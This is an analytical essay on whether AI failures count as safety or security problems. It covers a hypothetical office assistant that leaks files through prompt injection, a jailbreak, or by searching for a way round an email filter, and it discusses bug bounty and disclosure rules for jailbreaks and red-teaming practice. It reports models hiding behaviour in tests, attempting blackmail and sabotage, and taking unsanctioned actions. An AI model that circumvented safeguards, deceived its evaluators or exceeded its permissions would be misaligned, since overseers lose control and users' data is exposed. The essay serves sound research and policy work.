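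Some researchers have proposed using security scores such as CVSS to rate the harms that AI systems cause. Khlaaf objects that these scores measure damage to a system rather than harm caused by it. For example, a model might rank job applicants lower because of their ethnicity even though nobody has broken in, no data has leaked and the service is running normally. CVSS would have almost nothing to score, although Khlaaf rates this kind of bias as "critical".

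Khlaaf adds that such scores are subjective and lack academic rigour, and that they rate individual vulnerabilities when the fault may lie in the whole design. The objection is convincing when the failure is discrimination, but weaker for the leaked file, because CVSS covers loss of confidentiality.

Security specialists, for their part, object to hazard analysis on the grounds that nobody can use past frequencies to estimate the likelihood of an attack. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* describes a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to work while its main computers were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip but did not link the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine replaced the account number on his own card with somebody else's and withdrew the victim's money using his own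 PIN.

An accident would almost never change a card this way, so the bank's records could have shown a failure rate of zero for years. Then the criminal taught others the trick. The fraud led to at least two criminal trials and forced the bank to check every withdrawal online. Anderson and Needham compare designing against such people to programming "Satan's computer", which gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment, whereas ordinary engineering deals with "Murphy's computer", which goes wrong by chance. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier emphasises that an attacker also repeats what works.

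*Schneier on Security* gives two more reasons to distrust frequencies. Attackers respond to incentives, whereas thunderstorms and worn parts do not. There is also no authoritative data on successful attacks, partly because some victims cannot disclose them. Testing a language model's defences against a fixed list of known attacks can be similarly misleading, because real attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences with attacks adapted to each. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

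These objections are compatible because Khlaaf objects to how security scores rate harm, while the security specialists object to how hazard analysis rates likelihood. An analyst could keep hazard analysis's severity rating and, for deliberate attacks, replace its likelihood rating with a judgement about who would want to attack and what resources they would need. Khlaaf's framework could accommodate this, since it already counts threats as hazards. Khlaaf also concedes that estimating likelihood is an unsolved problem for machine learning even without attackers, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

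Safety engineers also prepare for rare disasters, so the contrast between averages and worst cases can be overstated. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of protection, backup systems and continuous checks of the assumptions behind the safety case, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome. However, safety engineers mostly don't have to assume that someone is trying to cause a disaster.

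### Retraining and patching

A programmer can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing the faulty code, then confirm that the attack no longer works. A language model has no faulty line to change, so the developer trains it further on examples of the failure, which makes the behaviour less likely for similar inputs. A safety team can count a fall from ten failures a day to one as progress. But in security research, as Qi and colleagues observe, a single successful attack is often enough to discredit a defence, so further training rarely counts as a patch.

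Security teams can often patch the software around the model instead. For example, the office assistant's email program could refuse to send a file outside the company until an employee approves it. Ordinary code enforces rules of this kind whatever the model does. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) studied such rules and found that they did not make AI agents less useful. That result probably depends on the task. An employee who has to approve 200 emails a day will lose time, and may stop reading them.

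The same paper argues that whether people call such a rule a safety or a security requirement depends on the risk they have in mind, not on how the rule is written. The approval rule could stop the leak whatever caused it, so the label doesn't change the remedy here. But the label could affect whether anyone thinks of the rule, because a team that regards the leak as a training problem may never look at the email program.

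### When the model looks for a way round

Suppose the assistant has to get a contract signed by tomorrow and the filter blocks the attachment, so the assistant pastes the text into the email instead. No outsider is attacking the company, so a threat model that lists only outsiders will miss this case. The failure is not random either, as *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues for capable AI systems in general. Such a system searches for inputs that serve its objective, and a more capable system is better at finding the rare inputs that cause a failure.

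Suppose the assistant starts looking for a way round the filter in one in 10,000 tasks, or 1,000 times a day, and the filter again has an independent 90% chance of stopping each attempt.

- If the assistant gives up after one attempt, there are 100 leaks a day.
- If it makes up to five attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and there are about 410 leaks a day.
- If one route is unguarded and the assistant always finds it, there are 1,000.

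How often the assistant starts to search depends on its training. Safety methods suit this problem because developers can measure the tendency and try to reduce it. Whether a search succeeds depends on how capable the assistant is and on the restrictions around it, so security methods are a good fit there, since they already assume that something will keep trying.

Recent work has applied the idea of an insider, someone who misuses access an organisation has given them, to AI. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to treat the AI models it uses for sensitive work as insider risks. The official US definitions they cite require only authorised access and a harmful action, taken "wittingly or unwittingly", so an investigator would not have to settle whether the model was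 confused, misaligned or too eager to finish its task.

This is a practical advantage because motives are hard to establish even in people. The company can respond the same day with ordinary security measures such as least privilege (giving the assistant only the permissions its task requires) and containment (running it where its actions cannot reach anything outside). *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) illustrates why permissions matter. It reports that in 10 of 122 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet without having to escape the test environment.

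The label also directly affects the rules. Pistillo and colleagues found that most US insider programmes apply to "a person" or "personnel", so an AI model with the same access as a cleared employee may fall outside them. Calling the model an insider would not be enough to change this, because the government would have to rewrite the definitions.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far, however, when they call the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human insiders. An agency can remove a dishonest employee by suspending them, but if it shuts down one copy of a model, every other copy still has the same parameters and probably the same tendency to misbehave. The agency can also examine years of an employee's conduct, whereas a new model has little history apart from its tests. The memorandum acknowledges that bad behaviour in those tests does not necessarily predict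 behaviour in real use.

Least privilege also makes an assistant less useful. An assistant that cannot send email cannot leak files by email, but it cannot do much of its job either. Containment blocks only the escape routes its designers thought of, and a persistent model is most likely to surprise them by finding one they missed.

The other approach is to treat the assistant's behaviour as a fault in its training. Khlaaf stresses that software failures are systematic, unlike the random failure of a worn part. They have a definite cause, and according to the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, only a change to the design or to another relevant factor can eliminate it. If training rewarded the assistant for finishing tasks and did too little to discourage getting round restrictions, the same fault should appear elsewhere. The assistant might use a colleague's login to reach a locked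 folder, or delete a check that its work keeps failing. Fixing the email program would not prevent these failures, but better training might, for every company that uses the model.

Treating the leak as a training fault also lets researchers use methods that forecast how often a failure will occur. Jones and colleagues applied their forecasts to power-seeking by models as well as to dangerous chemistry. Before selling the assistant to thousands of companies, a developer could in principle estimate how often it will try to evade a restriction.

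But the developer may not find the cause. It may lie in what the model learned from its data, which inspecting the design will not reveal. Khlaaf suggests extending formal checks to the origin and history of the data. These checks could take a long time, and the assistant keeps its access to the files unless somebody restricts it in the meantime.

It is also hard to confirm that retraining worked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* warns that advanced models may hide unsafe behaviour during tests, so a pass may be evidence of deception. A successfully corrected model would also pass, so a pass alone cannot show whether a model is corrected or deceptive. The forecasts also assume that requests in testing resemble those in use, and this assumption fails if the model can tell a test from real work.

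*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses "agentic insider threat" for an agent whose goals went wrong in training, without any outside attacker, and concludes that no test before release can detect it. This conclusion follows from the definition, which covers only agents that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, so it does not show how many misaligned agents would pass. Some clearly would not, since Pistillo and colleagues report experiments in which models attempted blackmail and sabotage.

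A company can contain the assistant before looking for the cause, but then it might never look. A security team could remove the assistant's permission to email strangers and close the case the same afternoon. If nobody tells the developer that the model bypassed a filter, the developer's other customers will keep using the same model with their permissions unchanged.

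## Who receives a report of a model flaw?

Suppose an outside researcher finds that the office assistant obeys instructions planted in documents, as in version (b), and wants to warn its developer. Software companies have handled such warnings for decades, but their procedures were designed for mistakes in code. AI companies have added separate rules for flaws in what a model has learned to do, and these differ between companies. Microsoft would treat version (b) as a security vulnerability, while OpenAI would handle it in a programme for safety flaws.

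### How researchers report ordinary software flaws

The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, has roughly six steps:

1. A researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor and explains how to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, and the vendor or another authorised body gives it a CVE number. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue in which each known flaw has its own number.
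3. Someone scores the flaw's severity, usually with CVSS.
4. The vendor releases a patch.
5. The vendor publishes an advisory that names the affected versions, and the researcher can then publish the findings.
6. Many vendors pay the researcher a reward, known as a bug bounty.

When Claude finds a flaw in open-source software, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before details become public. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, researchers traditionally kept quiet about a flaw for a few months but could still warn other affected parties in private. When a flaw affects several vendors, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute, can pass on the report and coordinate the fixes, as it has done since 1988.

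The CVE number mainly helps people who have never heard of the researcher. Companies run scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE catalogue, so they can miss a flaw that has no number.

### Why learned behaviour is hard to report

A researcher first has to show that the flaw is real, which is difficult when the same input triggers it on one run but not the next. For prompt injections that hijack an agent, OpenAI (2026) requires the behaviour to occur at least 50% of the time. Suppose a planted instruction makes the office assistant leak a file one time in five. The report would fall below the threshold, but an attacker who sent the document to 20 companies could expect about four files.

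*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated forum post that compares several companies' rules, calls the 50% requirement far too high. It also quotes a more flexible passage in OpenAI's rules, which lets the company accept an unreliable exploit if its impact is high and the researcher proves it was not a fluke. Some threshold is reasonable, since a developer cannot investigate every odd answer, but a fixed percentage does not account for how easily an attacker can try again.

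CVE numbers and advisories also depend on versions. A company that installs software can check whether it has version 2.1 or 2.2. When a company uses a model over the internet, the developer can retrain the model or change its filters for every customer at once, which may leave no old version to warn anyone about.

Confirming a fix is difficult too, because further training makes a behaviour less likely without removing it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof rules out a complete fix but does not show how hard the remaining jailbreaks are to find. The US think tank CNAS (2026) accepts that some weakness will always remain but argues that developers can still make attacks much harder.

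Publication also carries a different risk. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models, so one company's announcement could expose the others' customers.

### What four companies accept

Google used to handle reports of AI flaws through its abuse programme. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs fixing, from an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature and calls for protection against large-scale misuse. Google (2023) excluded harmful answers that people could already find online. According to the *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, Google moved AI reports to a separate programme in October 2025, partly to make the scope and rewards clearer.

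Google's new programme rewards reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or steal a model's parameters. Google wants people to report jailbreaks and alignment issues through each product's feedback function instead.

News reports disagree about whether Google's AI bug bounty covers prompt injection. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists it as out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as covered. Google probably judges an injection by its effect, since the forum post includes harmful actions caused by prompt injection among those that Google rewards. An instruction that makes the assistant write something rude would then be a content issue, while one that makes it send out a client's file would be a data leak, worth up to $15,000 in Google's more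 important products. A single panel applies both the abuse and the security reward tables and pays the higher amount, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one of those two labels should not lose money.

OpenAI opened a bug bounty for security flaws in April 2023 and asked researchers to send model safety issues through a separate form. In March 2026 it added a public Safety Bug Bounty for harmful issues that do not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The new programme covers prompt injection by third parties, data leaks that result from it and other harmful actions by AI agents. If a user can reach data or functions beyond their permissions, the report belongs in the security programme. Staff can move reports between the two programmes.

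The safety programme pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, and the security programme pays up to $100,000, according to DIGIT. These maximums cover different flaws, so they do not show that renaming a report would multiply its reward. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the security programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities when the safety programme opened, and the forum post later listed six rewarded reports in the safety programme. But the security programme had started almost three years before the safety programme.

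The public safety programme excludes jailbreaks, but a private programme can pay far more for one than the public programme's maximum. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised its reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak (one technique that works on many different harmful requests) that defeats its preset biological safety challenge. Researchers must apply to join the private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

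Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 covers vulnerabilities in its code and infrastructure. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), which are reported to a separate email address. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days but sets no deadline for answering messages to that address.

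Anthropic has also paid for universal jailbreaks in invitation-only programmes. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that the first accepted only flaws that consistently produced a variety of bad outputs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* lists a maximum reward of $25,000, and the forum post gives a more recent figure of $35,000.

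Microsoft extended its severity ratings to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (August 2023). Its current classification rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains. An injection that lets an attacker take another user's data is "Critical" if the user doesn't have to do anything, and "Important" if the user has to click something first. Version (b) would therefore be "Critical" if the assistant read incoming documents automatically, and probably "Important" if an employee had to open them.

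Microsoft classifies hate speech, unfair treatment of demographic groups and most other harmful content separately, as either in or out of scope, with no severity rating. Biased ranking of job applicants could be in scope but would go unrated, although Khlaaf considers such bias "critical". Microsoft does invite reports about harm to society, but an engineer who sorts reports by severity could not rank the unrated ones.

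| Company | Main programme for version (b) | Route for jailbreaks | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | AI reward programme | Feedback in the product | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI | Safety Bug Bounty | Private biology programme; no general route | $7,500 for safety; $100,000 for security; $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak |
| Anthropic | Security bounty, if the flaw is in its software | Email, private bounty or a programme for hacking-related jailbreaks | $35,000 for a universal jailbreak |
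| Microsoft | Security vulnerability process | Content review, unless there is a security impact | The classification sets ratings, not rewards |

### Why companies keep the channels apart

OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its reward programme in 2023 because they need extensive research by specialists, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The forum post quotes a similar reason for excluding disallowed content from the newer programme, which is that ordinary security fixes do not solve the problem. Google argues that a reward programme should bring in security and abuse reports quickly and pay for them promptly, whereas content problems need long-term work by people from several disciplines. A report made inside a product can also include the model's name and the context of the conversation, which engineers need to investigate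 the problem.

These reasons are convincing for a single rude or false answer, since millions of people could submit one and paying for each would do little to improve the model. They are less convincing for a universal jailbreak, because OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for those. A bounty can evidently handle them, at least when the company chooses the participants and sets the test questions in advance.

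Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixes always take a long time, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback function, they found no way to describe a method of attack rather than an individual answer, and they received no acknowledgement. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks independently, so both would benefit from better reporting channels.

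They also suggest that a company may leave a report unanswered because a written record of a known danger could help somebody sue it later. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's initial support for a bill that would have limited it. This shows that the incentive may exist, but not that any company ignored a report because of it.

### Three disputed reports

The security researcher Aonan Guan found that instructions hidden in material on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, could make AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how the companies responded to the reports. Anthropic received one in October 2025, raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4, which counts as critical, and paid $100 in November. GitHub at first called its case a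 known issue that it could not reproduce, but paid $500 in March 2026. Google paid an undisclosed sum.

All three companies therefore accepted the reports through their bounty programmes, but none of them issued a CVE number or published an advisory. Anthropic added a warning to its documentation. The company's May 2026 policy pays $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change describing a security risk. If the same rule applied in 2025, it would explain why the reward for a critical flaw was so small.

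The usual difficulty with versions is a poor excuse here, because the model was only one part of each product. Some customers were still running older versions of the software that connected the agents to GitHub, and an advisory could have told them to update. The Next Web also mentions three CVE numbers for flaws in another Anthropic product, which connects models to code repositories, so flaws in AI-related products can receive CVEs.

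Another report got less of a response. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told xAI, the developer of the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that included redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon. xAI's bounty programme excludes model issues and directs people to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address and received only an automatic reply. The company may have acted on the report without saying so, but an outside researcher could not know that. Publishing the method to get the company's attention would have been dangerous.

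The third dispute, in June 2026, was about whether a method reported for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 counted as a serious jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers allegedly got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them, and the report reached the US government. On 12 June the government put export controls on the model. Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

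Anthropic considered the reported method a borderline case involving routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models could do the same things. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the method more than 99% of the time. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, confirmed the result. By 30 June, Anthropic had announced the model's return.

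Anthropic also rejected a separate public jailbreak claim within days of the launch. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued the demonstration had not bypassed the model's safety classifiers. By that standard, getting past the refusals the model learned in training may not count as a jailbreak if another safeguard still works.

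### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the export controls, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help people carry out cyberattacks. It is working on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale combines four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- Breadth is how many different attacks or targets the same technique works for.
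- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The formula gives each jailbreak a level from 0 ("Informational") to 4 ("Critical"). Reviewers may raise the level if it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at level 0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

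Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have given attackers something new. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would score zero.

The scale favours the critics in the dispute over harmless jailbreaks, since a broken refusal counts only if it gives an attacker something extra. It also suits Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, because the capability gain would be low or zero if weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers demonstrated. This is a good reason for somebody other than the developer to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the measure wrong.

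Resilient Cyber objects that the scale leaves out what the model can access. The same technique could jailbreak a customer service chatbot or an agent that controls a company's main systems, with very different results. In version (c), for example, a user who talks the office assistant into sending a confidential file gains a document but no new ability to hack computers, so the jailbreak would probably stay at level 0, although CVSS would count the leak.

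OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, is developing a broader scoring system that covers misaligned agents as well as attacks on models. Resilient Cyber would like Anthropic's scale to become part of an independent effort like this, though its writer discloses being a founding member of the OWASP project.

### The office assistant under OpenAI's rules

Suppose the office assistant were an OpenAI product and the researcher reported each of its four failures. OpenAI's rules do not discuss this example, so the routes below are inferences from their wording.

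| Why the assistant sent the file | Likely route | What could stop the report |
|---|---|---|
| (a) It made a mistake | Safety bounty, as another harmful action by an agent | It may look like a one-off error |
| (b) It followed an instruction in a document | Safety bounty, as prompt injection | It has to work at least half the time |
| (c) A user talked it past a refusal | Security bounty if the user had no right to the file; otherwise possibly the safety bounty | OpenAI may class it as an ordinary jailbreak |
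| (d) Sending the file helped it finish a task | Safety bounty, as another harmful action by an agent | The researcher has to show plausible and material harm |

Versions (a) and (d) would reach the same desk under the same heading. The researcher would not have to prove whether the assistant was confused or misaligned, which helps because outsiders can rarely tell. The developer would still have to find out, because the two causes need different fixes.

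Version (b) goes to the safety programme, even though Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security problem. OpenAI uses "safety" here partly to mean AI-related harms that its older security programme did not cover.

Who handles version (c) depends on the user's permissions. If the user could not otherwise open the client's file, the assistant has given them unauthorised access, and OpenAI sends such cases to its security programme. An employee who could already open the file has gained no access, so the report would have to stress that sending the file was harmful, because OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse.

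### Legal protection for researchers

Testing someone else's system can break the law or the provider's terms of service. Many companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow certain rules. Anthropic's promise covers people who "research and disclose vulnerabilities" under its bug bounty policy. That policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, so someone who tests for them cannot be sure the promise applies. Anthropic also reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith.

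A test for bias fits such a promise even less well. A researcher might submit hundreds of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the model's rankings. The researcher has not broken into anything or found a loophole in the code, so there may be no "vulnerability" to disclose. Yet so many similar requests could look like misuse and get the researcher's account suspended. Testing jailbreaks conflicts more directly with developers' usage policies, which, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain, prohibit deliberately seeking harmful outputs.

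HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for many companies, records an ordinary safe harbour and an AI safe harbour in separate fields, which suggests that it does not assume the ordinary one covers AI testing. In its entry for an older disclosure programme run by Anthropic, the ordinary safe harbour field is marked yes and the AI field is empty, possibly only because nobody filled it in.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI developers protect public-interest safety researchers from lawsuits, through a legal safe harbour, and from losing their accounts, through a technical one. The technical safe harbour matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to researchers who can no longer access the model. A company would still need a way to tell researchers from attackers posing as researchers, since both may send the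 same requests.

Even a protected researcher may not be free to warn others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the NDAs in the private jailbreak programmes have no time limit, whereas researchers in software security customarily stayed silent for only a few months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers and findings under an NDA. A researcher who signs it and then finds that the same jailbreak works on another company's model may not be allowed to tell that company. It is sensible to keep the exact method secret when it could help someone build a weapon, but that does not require hiding that a jailbreak exists.

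Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a report without an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once Anthropic has agreed the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government over Fable 5. They reason that Anthropic kept its stricter rules for jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons, which could be at least as dangerous. Their explanation fits the timing, but Anthropic may also have been more willing to allow publication in cybersecurity because many people already know how to handle software vulnerabilities responsibly.

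### Proposals for a shared channel

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, wanted companies to accept reports about a much wider range of flaws. They proposed a standard report form with rules of conduct for researchers, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a system for passing reports to everyone affected. The researcher with the bias results would then use the same form as the one who found the prompt injection, and neither would first have to classify the flaw as a safety or security issue.

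Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would also score jailbreaks, coordinate fixes and pay rewards with money from the developers. CNAS proposes that the US government centrally collect reports of jailbreak incidents and assess their severity. A government office could reach every developer, but it might focus mostly on national security and have little interest in a hiring tool that discriminates.

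In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing coordination process. It gives researchers one place to send a report, but it cannot make a developer respond.

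## What should red teaming cover?

AI companies also look for flaws in their own models, and they usually call this red teaming. The term once meant playing the enemy in a war game. In AI it now covers at least four kinds of test, which need different testers and create work for different teams. A company that says it has red-teamed a model may mean that hackers tried to break into the software around it, or that temporary workers tried to make a chatbot say something offensive.

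### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

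Armed forces later used similar methods to question their own side's thinking. Shortly before the Yom Kippur War in 1973, Israeli analysts agreed that Arab troop movements were no threat. Israeli intelligence then set up a unit called Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite side") to argue against prevailing views. The US Army began teaching officers such methods at Fort Leavenworth after intelligence failures in Iraq. A red team of this kind looks for bad assumptions in a plan rather than attacking anything.

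Computer security mostly adopted the attacking role. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators play attackers against classified systems, and in the 1990s organisations hired "tiger teams" to do much the same. A modern exercise may combine hacking with deceptive emails to staff and attempts to get into the building. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes penetration testing, in which experts look for weaknesses in a computer system, from red teaming, which starts from a particular adversary and works out what that adversary could do.

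AI developers were using the term "red teaming" by 2022, but Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out that November, few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew it. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 people joined a public red-teaming exercise for chatbots.

### Four kinds of test

Security specialists try to break into the system around a model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, in an AI application. An attacker could have reached the application's internal resources by uploading a specially made video file. This was clearly a flaw because no outsider should have had that access. The flaw had nothing to do with the AI model, and the application's engineers fixed it by updating FFmpeg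 and cutting it off from the network.

Other testers try to get harmful output from the model itself. They may be employees, outside experts, paid crowdworkers or members of the public. A finding is an output that somebody judges harmful, such as an insulting email the office assistant writes to a client. The people who train the model or its filters usually have to fix the problem.

A third group of tests measures dangerous abilities, or what a model could do for someone who misused it. Microsoft's team connected a jailbroken language model to speech software to see whether the combination could run a telephone scam without human help. Developers often need specialists for such tests, since few people can judge whether a model's advice on biological weapons would work. Feffer and colleagues report that these experts sometimes get a version without safety guardrails. A high score isn't necessarily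 a flaw, because a model that can find software vulnerabilities can also help defenders, but somebody has to decide what safeguards the model needs. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models' abilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

Finally, alignment researchers test what a model does when nobody asks it to misbehave, as in version (d) of the office assistant's failure. In 2026 OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks computers outside the scope of a hacking exercise. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut this rate to less than 1% of what it was under simpler instructions. The people who write a model's instructions may therefore be able to reduce the problem before anyone retrains the model.

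| Test | Usual testers | What counts as a finding | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into the system | Security specialists | Access or data that the tester should not have | Engineers who maintain the software |
| Getting harmful output | Employees, experts, crowdworkers or the public | An answer that judges consider harmful | People who train the model and its filters |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | Specialists in hacking, biology or other fields | An ability that would help someone do serious harm | People who decide on safeguards and release |
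| Testing unprompted behaviour | Alignment researchers | A tendency to misbehave without a request | People who train the model and write its instructions |

### What counts as harmful?

Early studies of harmful output showed how hard it is to say what counts as a finding. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to an AI assistant and try to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". The assistant ran on one of four types of model, each in three sizes. One type had no explicit safety measures, and the others had different ones. The workers did not know which model they were attacking.

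After each message, a worker saw two possible answers and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic trained a scoring model on these choices and used it to make its assistants less harmful, so the same exercise found failures and supplied data for fixing them.

The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35% of them successful. Among the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend. Another safety measure, which worked at every size, was to generate 16 answers and show the worker only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful, but these answers tended to be harmless because they were evasive. The largest model had 52 billion parameters and is long out of date, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

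The problem of judging the answers has lasted longer. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' opinions. They then asked three other people to review each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement on how well an attack had succeeded was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.55 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no and left out the attacker's opinion, but whether the red team had found something still depended heavily on who was judging.

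The large number of attacks also makes the coverage look broader than it was. About 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks, or roughly 600 each. Anthropic paid most workers by the set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insult beginning with a given letter. Nobody in the study attacked the models' ability to write code. The researchers also knew that asking the model to play a malevolent character could succeed, but that trick did not appear in the data they released.

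In August 2023, hackers at DEF CON, a security conference in Las Vegas, tested eight companies' models without knowing whose model they were testing. AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, by the organiser Sven Cattell, says the organisers wanted a mix of security and safety challenges. The White House science office supported the event, partly because it suited the office's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

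One of the 21 challenges was to extract a hidden credit card number. Another was to persuade a model playing a systems administrator to grant the participant administrator rights at an imaginary company. In others, participants had to get the model to produce a wrong calculation, a made-up landmark or a demographic stereotype. The organisers' figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge* show that 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them for grading. Judges accepted 2,702, or about 42%, although the organisers' slides give the rate as 45.39%.

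Hackers found wrong answers the easiest failures to produce, with success rates of 76% for faulty maths and 61% for false geography, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Most attackers would gain nothing from a wrong sum, so it would rarely be a security problem by the standard Gilmer and colleagues proposed for adversarial examples, but it could still hurt someone who trusted the answer.

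Judges could check a credit card number against the hidden one, but they had more trouble assessing answers about the value of people. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a challenge to make a model call one group of people less valuable than another. One participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions. Some judges thought the answer was only about the profession's value to society. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, disagreed, because who becomes a doctor is not random.

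The 2024 event at DEF CON gave the testers a clearer target. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers tested a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, explains that the event counted behaviour as a flaw if it significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model should behave. Participants also had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad result. Using the model card as the standard makes judging easier but could favour developers who promise very little in it. The organisers partly avoided this by also rewarding participants who showed that OLMo's documentation needed to disclose more.

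### The US government's definition

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the term "red-teaming" eight times. Its definition, which Feffer and colleagues reproduce, begins with "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The flaws could include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse. All four kinds of test fit this definition, but it did not require a developer to carry out more than one.

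The definition mattered because the order told the Department of Commerce and other agencies to write guidelines for AI safety and security, including procedures for red teaming. Feffer and colleagues object that the definition did not settle which flaws testers should look for, who should test, or who should deal with the results. They also read public comments sent to the US standards agency NIST and found that even companies experienced in red teaming wanted more concrete guidance.

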